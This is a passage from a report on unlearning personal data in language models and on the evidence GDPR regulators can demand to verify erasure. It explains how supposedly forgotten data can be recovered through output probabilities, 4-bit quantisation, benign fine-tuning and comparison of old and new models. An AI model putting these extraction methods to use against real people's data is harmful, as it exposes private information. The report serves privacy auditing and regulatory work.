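The other benchmark, *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024), uses real text from BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books. It tests six requirements. The model should not reproduce the forgotten text, answer questions about it or reveal that it was in the training data. The model should keep its other abilities, and the unlearning method should handle large forget sets and several requests in succession.

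The researchers tested eight methods on models with 7 billion parameters. The table shows some of their results for news. Scores range from 0 to 100 and measure how closely the model's answers match the correct ones.

| Model | Questions about forgotten news | Questions about retained news |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.9 | 55.2 |
| Retrained without the forgotten news | 33.1 | 55.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 |
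| Gradient difference | 31.0 | 27.3 |
| NPO | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| NPO with training on the retain set | 54.6 | 40.5 |

The retrained model scored 33.1 on articles it had never processed, probably because it could guess some answers or use some of the right words. A score of zero therefore does not indicate ideal forgetting. Gradient ascent scored zero by destroying the model's ability to answer anything. Gradient difference came close to the retrained model on the forgotten news but lost half its score on the rest.

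Performance also fell when the researchers enlarged the forget set from 0.8 million to 3.3 million tokens, and when they handled four requests in sequence. A company with a steady stream of erasure requests would face both problems. Lee and colleagues concluded that the methods available in 2024 were not ready for deployment.

### Newer tests on personal data

TOFU and MUSE mainly test whether a model gives the forgotten information when asked. *PrivUn* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also tested whether someone could recover it. The researchers fine-tuned a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on personal details from the Enron emails and compared 19 unlearning methods. For four of these methods, the table shows the share of details that the model disclosed after the researchers applied the method to a fifth of the details.

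| Model | Direct questions | Questions with examples in the prompt | After further fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 14.53% | 29.94% | 60.60% |
| Retrained without the details | 0.02% | 4.95% | 13.14% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.49% | 0.49% | 54.27% |
| NPO | 0.49% | 0.24% | 56.83% |
| Direct preference optimisation | 0.00% | 30.61% | 65.98% |
| RMU | 0.00% | 0.00% | 18.32% |

An examiner who asked only direct questions would have passed all four methods. After further fine-tuning, three of the models again disclosed more than half of the details, while the retrained model, which serves as the control, disclosed 13%. Some of these answers may be guesses, since company email addresses follow a pattern, and Llama's original training data may also have included the Enron emails. The gap between 13% and more than 50% is much too large for either possibility to explain.

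RMU came closest to the retrained model, but its score for questions about news fell from 27.35 to 8.35. Some other methods increased disclosure even for direct questions. One of them, which trained the model on both the retain set and answers belonging to other questions, raised disclosure from 14.53% to 40.73%.

Gradient ascent suppressed details outside its forget set almost as well as those in it. When asked directly, the model disclosed 0.43% of the details outside the set. This makes it harder to interpret an answer that omits one person's data. If Anna Keller's address no longer appears, the model may have become less likely to give out any address. The examiner should therefore also ask about comparable people who made no erasure request, and check whether the answers about them have changed.

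Hu and colleagues examined what an auditor with full access to a model's weights can find. They invented 400 people and gave each a year of birth, a blood type, a postcode and a social insurance number. They fine-tuned models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on these data, then applied five unlearning methods. One version of gradient ascent appeared to work perfectly on postcodes because the model answered every question with nonsense, but the researchers recovered nearly 97% of the postcode information from traces in the model's probabilities.

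Researchers also trained a model to refuse questions about birth years. When they estimated birth years from the probabilities it gave to possible years, the average error fell to less than a year. The same techniques recovered no postcodes or insurance numbers from a model trained without the forgotten data, so the techniques were not just producing lucky guesses.

The postcode result comes from only 20 questions about five people, using data that the researchers had made the model memorise completely, so it does not show that an auditor could recover 97% of real people's data from a commercial model. Still, it shows that a refusal, or even a nonsensical answer, is poor evidence that data has been removed. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model could inspect the probabilities in this way, but ordinary users of an online chatbot could not.

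### Compression can bring information back

Before using a model, companies often compress it by storing each weight with fewer bits. This is called quantisation. Going from 16 bits per weight to 4 reduces a model to about a quarter of its size.

Four bits allow only 16 values, so the software rounds each weight to the nearest one. Suppose the weights range from −0.8 to 0.8, so the permitted values are 0.1 apart. If unlearning changes a weight from 0.32 to 0.33, both numbers round to 0.3 and the change disappears. With 8 bits, the values are only 0.00625 apart, so the two numbers stay different. Developers usually keep the changes small during unlearning to protect the model's other abilities, so the changes are easily lost in rounding.

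*Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect using MUSE. With unlearning methods designed to preserve the model's other abilities, an average of 21% of the knowledge meant to be forgotten remained before compression and 83% after compression to 4 bits. The table gives examples from the Harry Potter test, with scores for how closely the model's continuations match the books.

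| Model | Uncompressed | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| Retrained without the books | 14.3 | Not reported | 13.6 |
| Gradient difference | 0.0 | 0.8 | 17.9 |
| NPO with training on the retain set | 0.4 | 0.9 | 66.0 |

Compression raised the NPO model's match with the memorised text from almost nothing to most of the original model's level. It did not have this effect on the retrained model, which had no memorised text to recover. Two more elaborate ways of rounding to 4 bits gave similar results on the news articles.

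Zhang and colleagues also tried to prevent the recovery by making larger changes to selected parts of the model. After unlearning with gradient difference, the model then scored 0 on the books even when compressed to 4 bits, but it also scored 0 on a test of factual knowledge, down from 6.7 with the ordinary method.

Later studies confirm that the problem exists but disagree about its size. *QUAIL* (2026) reports that more than 80% of forgotten knowledge returned in some settings. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) found recovery in every gradient-based method it tested, but the increases were only 0.06 to 0.07. Hu and colleagues experimented with invented personal data and found that compression alone recovered little of it. They argue that results for books and general knowledge may not carry over to isolated facts such as postcodes.

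Khan and Sohel (2026), in *DurableUn*, found that simulated 4-bit compression partly reversed unlearning in a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. On TOFU, accuracy on the forgotten authors rose from 0.028 to 0.262 after unlearning with gradient ascent, and from 0.008 to 0.151 with gradient difference. They had changed only an adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to the model. When they merged the adapter into the model and compressed the whole, the 4-bit effect did not appear.

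Khan and Sohel also describe 8-bit compression as harmless, but their figures are hard to accept. After compression, accuracy on the authors to be forgotten was 0 for every method, including several that had forgotten little and had scored about 0.6 before. Zhang and colleagues' 8-bit results are better evidence.

Some newer methods largely withstand compression. *KUDA* (2026) found no consistent recovery of forgotten material at 8 or 4 bits, although 4-bit compression made the model somewhat less useful. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports slightly lower scores on the forgotten Harry Potter books after compression. On news, the score for reproducing forgotten text rose from 1.10 to 5.79, still well below the 20.8 that Lee and colleagues measured for a retrained model. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction*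 (2026) kept the compressed model close to the uncompressed one on news by targeting only about 0.1% of the weights.

Recovery through compression is therefore a weakness of only some unlearning methods, but an examiner cannot assume that a developer has used a more robust one. If the developer runs a 4-bit version of its chatbot, a test of the 16-bit version may miss leaks that users will encounter.

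### Further fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can restore forgotten information even if the new training data do not contain it. In one experiment in *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), researchers made a model forget a passage from a Harry Potter novel. Forgotten passages returned after they fine-tuned the model on descriptions of characters. Deeb and Roger removed knowledge about business and found that fine-tuning on unrelated subjects such as chemistry could restore it.

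These results are strong evidence that the information had stayed in the weights, because a text about chemistry cannot teach a model the missing facts about business. Unlearning had apparently only made the model less likely to use those facts.

PrivUn offers a partial explanation. Chen and colleagues found that most methods mainly changed the network's last layers and left the middle layers largely unchanged. RMU, which acts on the middle layers, held up better in their tests. Acting on several layers at once also reduced recovery, but the model still disclosed about 30% of the details after fine-tuning.

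This matters most when a developer supplies its model to other companies. A bank that fine-tunes the model on its own customer service records might unintentionally restore the model's ability to reveal Anna Keller's debts, and neither the bank nor the developer would have a reason to check. An examiner can test for this by fine-tuning a copy of the unlearned model on harmless data and repeating the questions, but a pass applies only to the kinds of fine-tuning the examiner tried.

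### Why membership inference is weak evidence

A membership test gives a text a score and classifies it as training data if the score crosses a threshold. Suppose the test classifies the article about Anna Keller as training data after unlearning. This is good evidence that the removal failed if the test misclassifies only one in 1,000 articles that were not in the training data, but very weak evidence if it misclassifies one in three.

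For a large language model, this false-positive rate is usually unknown. Measuring it properly requires comparable models that were definitely not trained on the article. Maini and colleagues note that the guidelines for a 2023 unlearning competition involved training and unlearning more than 500 copies of a model, which is not feasible for a large language model.

Estimating the rate from texts that the developer never used, such as articles published after training, takes fewer resources. But newer articles cover different events and use different names, so the test may detect their date instead of their absence from the training data. MUSE reduces this problem by randomly dividing articles from the same period into forgotten, retained and unused groups. An outside examiner can rarely do the same, because the developer has usually trained on all the comparable text it could find.

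A negative result is no more reliable. Shrishak points out that a well-developed model may resist membership inference from the start, in which case the test cannot show whether unlearning changed anything. Chen and colleagues ran into this problem with the Enron details. A common membership test scored 0.436 before unlearning and 0.424 afterwards, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

In the original MUSE model, the same test almost perfectly separated news articles to be forgotten from those not used in training, so its usefulness depends heavily on the model and the data. For models trained on very large datasets, even tests that use many reference models perform only modestly. An examiner should at least show that a test could detect the article before unlearning. Otherwise, if the test doesn't detect it afterwards, that isn't evidence of removal.

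### How removal can reveal the person removed

Someone with access to both the old and new versions of a model can compare their answers about the same people. Suppose the old version assigns a 60% probability to the statement that Anna Keller's café failed and the new version assigns 2%, while the probabilities for other business owners in the village barely change. The difference suggests that the developer has removed data about her, and the old version still supplies the information.

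Graßhoff and colleagues warn that both exact and approximate unlearning create a risk that comparing the old and new models will reveal the deleted data, because even a perfectly retrained model differs from the old one where that data had an influence. Such comparisons have allowed researchers to reconstruct deleted data and, in studies they cite, have made membership inference more successful.

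The danger is greatest when membership in the training data is sensitive, as with a model trained only on the records of HIV patients. If the developer later removed one patient's record, comparing the models from before and after the removal could reveal that the patient had HIV. A patient who requests erasure may therefore become easier to identify than those who do not.

Removal can even be detected without the old version of the model. Lee and colleagues describe over-unlearning, where a method makes the forgotten text far less likely than text the model has never encountered. If the model gives a typical unknown person's address a probability of one in 10,000 and Anna Keller's one in a billion, a tester can tell from the unusually low figure that someone has tampered with it. In MUSE, several methods left this kind of trace, while others changed the model too little, so the text was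 still recognisable as training data.

A developer can make it harder to compare a model's answers before and after unlearning by combining many removals with an ordinary update, so that answers about many people change at once. This offers less protection against someone who already has a particular person in mind, such as a former business partner who saved the chatbot's earlier replies about that person.

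## Proof of the procedure and the evidence a regulator can accept

An authority cannot confirm from a model's weights alone that a developer removed someone's data, because training with or without those data can in principle produce the same weights. A developer can instead offer evidence of how it produced the model. Researchers have developed a way to check a complete training run for a model with 1.6 billion parameters, but not for a large commercial chatbot. No authority appears to have published a test that unlearning must pass.

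### Why the weights do not settle the matter

The survey *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025) divides methods of verifying unlearning into those that examine a model's replies and those that examine its internal parameters. Both start from the finished model. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that the finished model cannot be enough:

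1. Training changes the weights in steps. Each step depends on the current weights and on the average adjustment that a batch of records calls for.
2. Different batches can have the same average. Suppose Anna Keller's sentence calls for a weight to rise by 3, and the other sentence in its batch calls for a rise of 1. Two unrelated sentences that each call for a rise of 2 have the same effect.
3. Training without her sentence could therefore pass through the same weights and end at the same model.
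4. If the same weights can arise either way, nothing in them proves which way they arose.
5. Unlearning is therefore a property of the procedure. A developer can only prove that it used a particular method, and that this method removes a record's influence.

The second premise is the one most open to doubt, because in a real model the averages have to match for every weight at once. Thudi and colleagues show that large batches make a close match more likely. If the adjustments for single records have a total variance of σ², the average over a random batch of b records satisfies:

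P(distance from the overall mean ≥ ε) ≤ σ² / (bε²)

With σ² = 1 and ε = 0.1, this limit is 10% for batches of 1,000 records and 0.1% for batches of 100,000. Two very large batches usually produce almost the same adjustment, even if they contain different records. In experiments with a small model that recognises handwritten digits, the researchers found substitute batches that reproduced a training step with an error of about 0.000001.

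A leak is still good evidence that removal failed. A developer also cannot leave the weights unchanged and argue that different training text might have produced them, because the comparison in the EDPB's draft guidelines on anonymisation depends on what a model actually learns without the person's data.

### How hard an exact match is

Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) argue in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* that an informed examiner can usually detect the difference between a close match and an exact one. Some difference is normal when someone repeats a training step, because computers round numbers and different chips add them in different orders. With three significant digits, for example, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

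The researchers measured these rounding differences in four models with 1,601 to 5.7 million parameters, then compared them with the errors from substitute batches. When every record in the substitute batch differed from the original, the error was at least 10,000 times the largest rounding difference in two number formats and at least 100 times in a third. When only one record differed, as after a single erasure request, the error ranged from about the size of the rounding difference to nearly 100,000 times as large.

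The examiner also needs to know how large a difference rounding can cause. In one test, repeating a step on the same type of chip gave a difference of about 0.00000001, but in another, two types of chip differed by about 0.000001. An examiner who used the smaller figure as the limit could reject an honest developer's records. Suliman and colleagues report that Baluta and colleagues would allow no difference at all and proved that existing substitution methods cannot achieve an exact match. That rule works only if the examiner has the original hardware, software and random seeds.

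*The Measure of Deception* (Dixit, Hui and Saab, 2025) proves that, under mild conditions, the set of records whose effect matches that of a given record to within ε shrinks in proportion to ε^((d−r)/2) or faster, where d is the number of values that describe a record and r depends on the model. With d = 10 and r = 2, making the tolerance ten times as strict shrinks the set at least 10,000-fold.

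An accidental match is therefore extremely unlikely. Someone could still search for one deliberately, but Dixit and colleagues expect the resulting records to look unusual enough for statistical tests to detect them. Their proofs do not apply directly to text, because they treat records as points in a continuous space and text consists of separate tokens.

These replies weaken the claim that a developer can easily attribute the same weights to different training data. The final weights alone still cannot prove that data was removed, because every check the replies describe also requires a record of the training.

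### Training logs and repeated steps

A training log contains saved copies of the weights, called checkpoints, together with the batches and settings used between them. An examiner loads a checkpoint, repeats the training up to the next one and compares the result with the saved copy. At four bytes per weight, one checkpoint of a model with 8 billion parameters takes 32 gigabytes, so 100 of them take 3.2 terabytes, which a developer of such a model can afford to store.

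If the examiner checks only parts of a log, the authority still has to trust the developer for the rest. Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025) warn in *Verde* that such schemes lack rigorous guarantees, and a dishonest provider can satisfy some of them.

A log is much stronger evidence if the training it records can be repeated exactly. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) achieved this across three types of graphics chip for a version of GPT-2 with 117 million parameters. In September 2026 the company Gensyn extended it to a model with 1.61 billion parameters, described in *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026). Gensyn's software adds numbers in the same order on every machine and fixes the order of the training documents, so anyone can repeat any step on ordinary hardware and get the same result to the last bit.

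Gensyn published the training data, the code, a checkpoint for every 100 steps and a hash for each step. A hash is a short code calculated from data, which changes if the data change. The method made training about five times as expensive as with optimised software. Partly for that reason, Gensyn trained Open-1B on only a tenth as much text as a comparable model, and Open-1B performed worse on benchmarks.

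Repeating a few training steps proves little about whether the developer used one person's data. Open-1B's training used 400 billion tokens in batches of about 4.7 million, or roughly 85,000 steps. If the developer had secretly used the article about Anna Keller's debts in one step, an examiner who repeated 1,000 randomly chosen steps would have a 1.2% chance of finding it. With 40 copies in 40 different steps, the chance of finding at least one would be about 38%. Donaghy and colleagues therefore want many volunteers to share the work until they have covered every step.

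Checking a training log by repeating its steps suits a public dataset better than one full of personal data, which an authority would have to examine in confidence. After an erasure, nobody can repeat an old step that used the deleted article unless someone keeps a copy. The log of a new training run without the article avoids this problem.

An authority could also have two organisations carry out the same training independently. In the system that Arun and colleagues propose, a referee compares hashes of the two organisations' checkpoints and finds the first training step where they differ. The referee then narrows the dispute to a single operation and recalculates only that. The method identifies the correct result if at least one organisation is honest. It costs at least twice as much as training once, and cost less than ten times as much in their tests.

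If the developer retrained the model from scratch, a complete repetition of the procedure proves that the new model came from the listed documents, and the examiner can search that list for the article. If the developer used gradient ascent, repetition proves only that the developer carried out the steps, and information about the debts could still resurface when someone compresses or fine-tunes the model.

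### Planted test records

An authority could ask a developer to add invented records to the training data, then test whether the developer can remove them from the trained model. Suppose the authority supplies 100 invented people with addresses, and the trained model discloses 40 of the addresses. The authority then asks the developer to remove 50 people, including 20 of the 40 whose addresses were disclosed. If the new version no longer discloses those 20 addresses but still discloses the other 20, the method probably removed the chosen records rather than just suppressing addresses in general.

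Testing with planted records takes much less computation than repeating the training, but the authority must trust the developer to treat invented and real people alike. *SMS* (2025) points out that removing planted records cannot confirm that a company has removed anyone's genuine data. An invented address that occurs once is also much easier to find than a story about a failed café that appears on 400 websites.

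*SMS* proposes linking a hidden signal to users' genuine records so that users can check whether the signal has disappeared. The developer must embed the signal during training. The experiments covered three standard datasets. The Hubble models, which have up to 8 billion parameters, show that material can at least be planted in larger models.

### Secure hardware

A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a computer that even the machine's operator cannot read or alter. When a program starts there, the hardware hashes it and signs the hash with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. *Towards Verifiable Federated Unlearning* (2025) explains that this signed report, called an attestation, can prove that a genuine secure environment loaded the expected unlearning program.

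The authority has to trust the hardware manufacturer. It must separately judge whether the program removes data effectively and whether the developer gave the program every copy of the article.

Secure hardware may be more useful for testing a finished model. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes a procedure in which a regulator and an auditor agree on a test program and its questions. The auditor loads these into the secure environment in encrypted form, and the company does the same with its model. A public log then records the result and the attestation. People who later use the model can check that it is the one the auditor tested, so the company cannot pass the test with a clean version and offer a different one.

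Running a model this way adds little overhead. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), the encrypted connection in NVIDIA's system adds less than 7% for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and almost nothing for one with 70 billion. Training is harder to protect because it can occupy thousands of chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concluded in April that the technology suited tasks on a single graphics chip better than complete training runs. By August, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) described protection that covers several connected chips. That makes larger tests and fine-tuning more practical, but it still falls far short of securing a cluster of thousands.

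Other designs run the heavy computation on ordinary chips and check samples of it in secure hardware. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) applies this approach to fine-tuning, and *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) applies it to training with differential privacy. Sampling saves money but can miss a small violation, as with Open-1B's 85,000 steps.

### Cryptographic proofs

A zero-knowledge proof can show that a company performed a calculation correctly without revealing the model's weights or training data. The company first publishes a cryptographic commitment, which hides the weights but prevents the company from swapping them for others later. The authority then has to trust only the mathematics and the software that implements it. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), such proofs can cover a single reply, every step of training, or one property of the training, such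 as the noise added for differential privacy.

*zkUnlearner* (2025) applies zero-knowledge proofs to erasure. The developer retrains without the record and proves that the new model came from the reduced dataset. The researchers designed the system to make it hard for the developer to substitute other data. Like a repeated run, however, the proof covers only the records that the developer removed, so it would not reveal a paraphrase of the article elsewhere in the dataset.

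The main obstacle is the amount of computation required. Arun and colleagues estimate that producing such a proof takes at least 10,000 times as much work as the calculation itself. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) report in *zkLLMPoT* that one earlier system needed about 15 minutes per training step for VGG-11, an image model. At that speed, 85,000 steps would take almost two and a half years, and each training step of a large language model requires far more computation.

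Proofs of fine-tuning take much less computation if the developer trains only an adapter, as in *VeriLoRA* (2025). The system in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) needed 16.8 seconds per step in one configuration, or about 47 hours for 10,000 steps. A laptop could check the final proof in less than a fifth of a second. But training an adapter leaves the original weights unchanged, along with anything they have memorised, so as a method of unlearning it falls well short of erasure.

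Liang and colleagues' method proves a property of the finished model, which avoids the computation needed to prove its training. The developer first commits to the weights, and the authority then chooses its test texts, such as the sentence about Anna Keller's debts. The developer must prove how well the model predicts these texts and can no longer adjust it to the test. For a model with 13 billion parameters, generating the proof took 131 seconds and checking it took less than half a second. These times come from benchmarks of the model's main operations, not from a complete audit.

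This proof guarantees that the test result is genuine, but not that the developer removed anything. It also applies to a copy of the weights rounded to integers. Since rounding can change what a model discloses, the authority would have to make sure that the tested copy behaves like the version people use.

### What the law requires a company to show

The GDPR does not specify how a company must prove erasure. Its accountability duty puts the burden of proof on the company, not on Anna Keller.

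The EDPB's standard of an "insignificant" likelihood applies to the separate claim that a whole model is anonymous. A developer could meet Anna Keller's request and still fail that test if the model outputs someone else's address.

Articles 25 and 32 of the GDPR require companies to consider the state of the art, the cost and the risks to people when they choose protective measures. The standard for adequate evidence will therefore change, for example when researchers find a new way to recover text that was supposedly removed from a model, as they did in 2024 using compression. Article 17 does not mention the state of the art, so incomplete removal does not count as erasure even if no good method exists.

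Proportionality limits what an authority can demand. Demanding that an entire training run be repeated to check that a politician's birth date was removed would be excessive. The same demand could be reasonable for a small model trained on patient records, because the data are sensitive and repeating the run takes little compute.

### No published acceptance test

These principles do not set a minimum standard for unlearning, and no European authority appears to have set one. The EDPB's 2024 opinion lists evidence of anonymity but gives no thresholds. Under its draft guidelines on web scraping, unlearning would be acceptable if it can one day guarantee deletion, but this condition sets a goal without a test for meeting it. Graßhoff and colleagues found in June 2026 that no standard mechanism for verifying unlearning exists.

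Shrishak's expert report, which the EDPB published in January 2025, briefly describes how developers verify unlearning. They usually measure the model's performance on the forgotten data and on the remaining data, compare the model with a retrained one, or run a membership test. They often count unlearning as successful if the membership test does no better than chance. Shrishak calls this test unreliable and finds that approximate unlearning lacks strong guarantees. He also cites Thudi and colleagues' finding that models trained on entirely different data can have similar weights.

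Shrishak recommends that developers record where their data came from and log changes to the model so that they can respond to later requests. He considers records of the data necessary but not sufficient, because they do not show how the data influenced the model. The report sets no threshold for passing verification, and its section on verification does not discuss secure hardware or cryptographic proofs. Shrishak submitted it in March 2024, before much of the research described here, and it does not necessarily express the EDPB's position.

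### Which evidence answers which question

An authority may need to know whether a developer removed a record, whether anyone can still obtain it, whether the whole model is anonymous, or whether the company obeyed an order. Each question calls for different evidence:

| Evidence | Was this record removed? | Can it still be obtained? | Is the model anonymous? | Was an order obeyed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
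| Tests of the finished model | A leak shows that removal failed; a pass does not prove removal | A leak proves it; a pass covers only the attacks tried | Necessary, but never conclusive | Useful if the order was to stop certain outputs |
| Training log with spot checks | Supports the claim if the log is honest | No | Supporting documentation | Shows which steps the company reports |
| Complete repetition of training | Yes, for listed texts after retraining | Not without further tests | Shows which data and safeguards the developer used | Yes, if the order was to retrain |
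| Planted records | Only for the planted records | Only for the planted records | Gives a rough idea of leakage | Weak evidence that the method works |
| Secure hardware | Yes, if the whole retraining took place inside it | As far as the approved test can show | As far as the approved test can show | Yes, if the order specified the program |
| Cryptographic proof of training | Yes, for listed texts, but so far only for small models | No | Can prove the use of differential privacy | Yes, without disclosing the data |
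| Cryptographic proof of a test result | No | Only for the texts tested | One test among many | Yes, if the order set a measurable limit |

The claim that a model is anonymous is the hardest to support, because it covers every person in the training data and every reasonably likely method of extraction. Compliance with an order can be the easiest to check, depending on how the order is worded. An order to "remove all data about Anna Keller from the model" leaves the company and the authority to argue about what counts as removal.

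The authority could instead order the developer to delete the article and every recognisable copy, retrain without them, withdraw the old model by a fixed date and pass an agreed test on the version people use. It could check each part separately. The test would still be necessary, because a developer could follow the other instructions and miss a translation of the article.

None of the evidence in the table proves that a company has destroyed its last copy of the old weights. For that, an authority has to rely on inspections, written assurances and the threat of a fine.

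### Can the authorities check it?

The authorities' investigative powers under Article 58 extend to logs, datasets and weights. These powers are harder to enforce if the computers are in California, where a European authority cannot simply inspect them. Much of the evidence also does not exist for models already in use. A developer that kept no checkpoints and planted no test records cannot produce them afterwards, although the authority can require them for the next version.

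Thudi and colleagues suggest that a regulator trusted by users could bear the cost of verification. This is unrealistic for large models, since repeating a €50 million training run even once would cost more than the annual budget of Ireland's DPC. An authority can afford other checks, such as comparing an attested hash with the approved one, verifying a cryptographic proof on a laptop, or repeating a single training step of a model like Open-1B on an ordinary graphics card. Because the company must demonstrate compliance, it can be made to pay for producing the evidence.

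Expertise is harder to shift to the company, because a valid proof is worthless if the test the model passed was a bad one. The DPC probably has few people who could recognise a bad test, and smaller authorities probably have fewer. They could share the work through the EDPB's Support Pool of Experts, which commissioned Shrishak's report and can also pay contractors to develop tools. A shared test program would need regular updates as new attacks appear, but the authorities would not each have to design their own.
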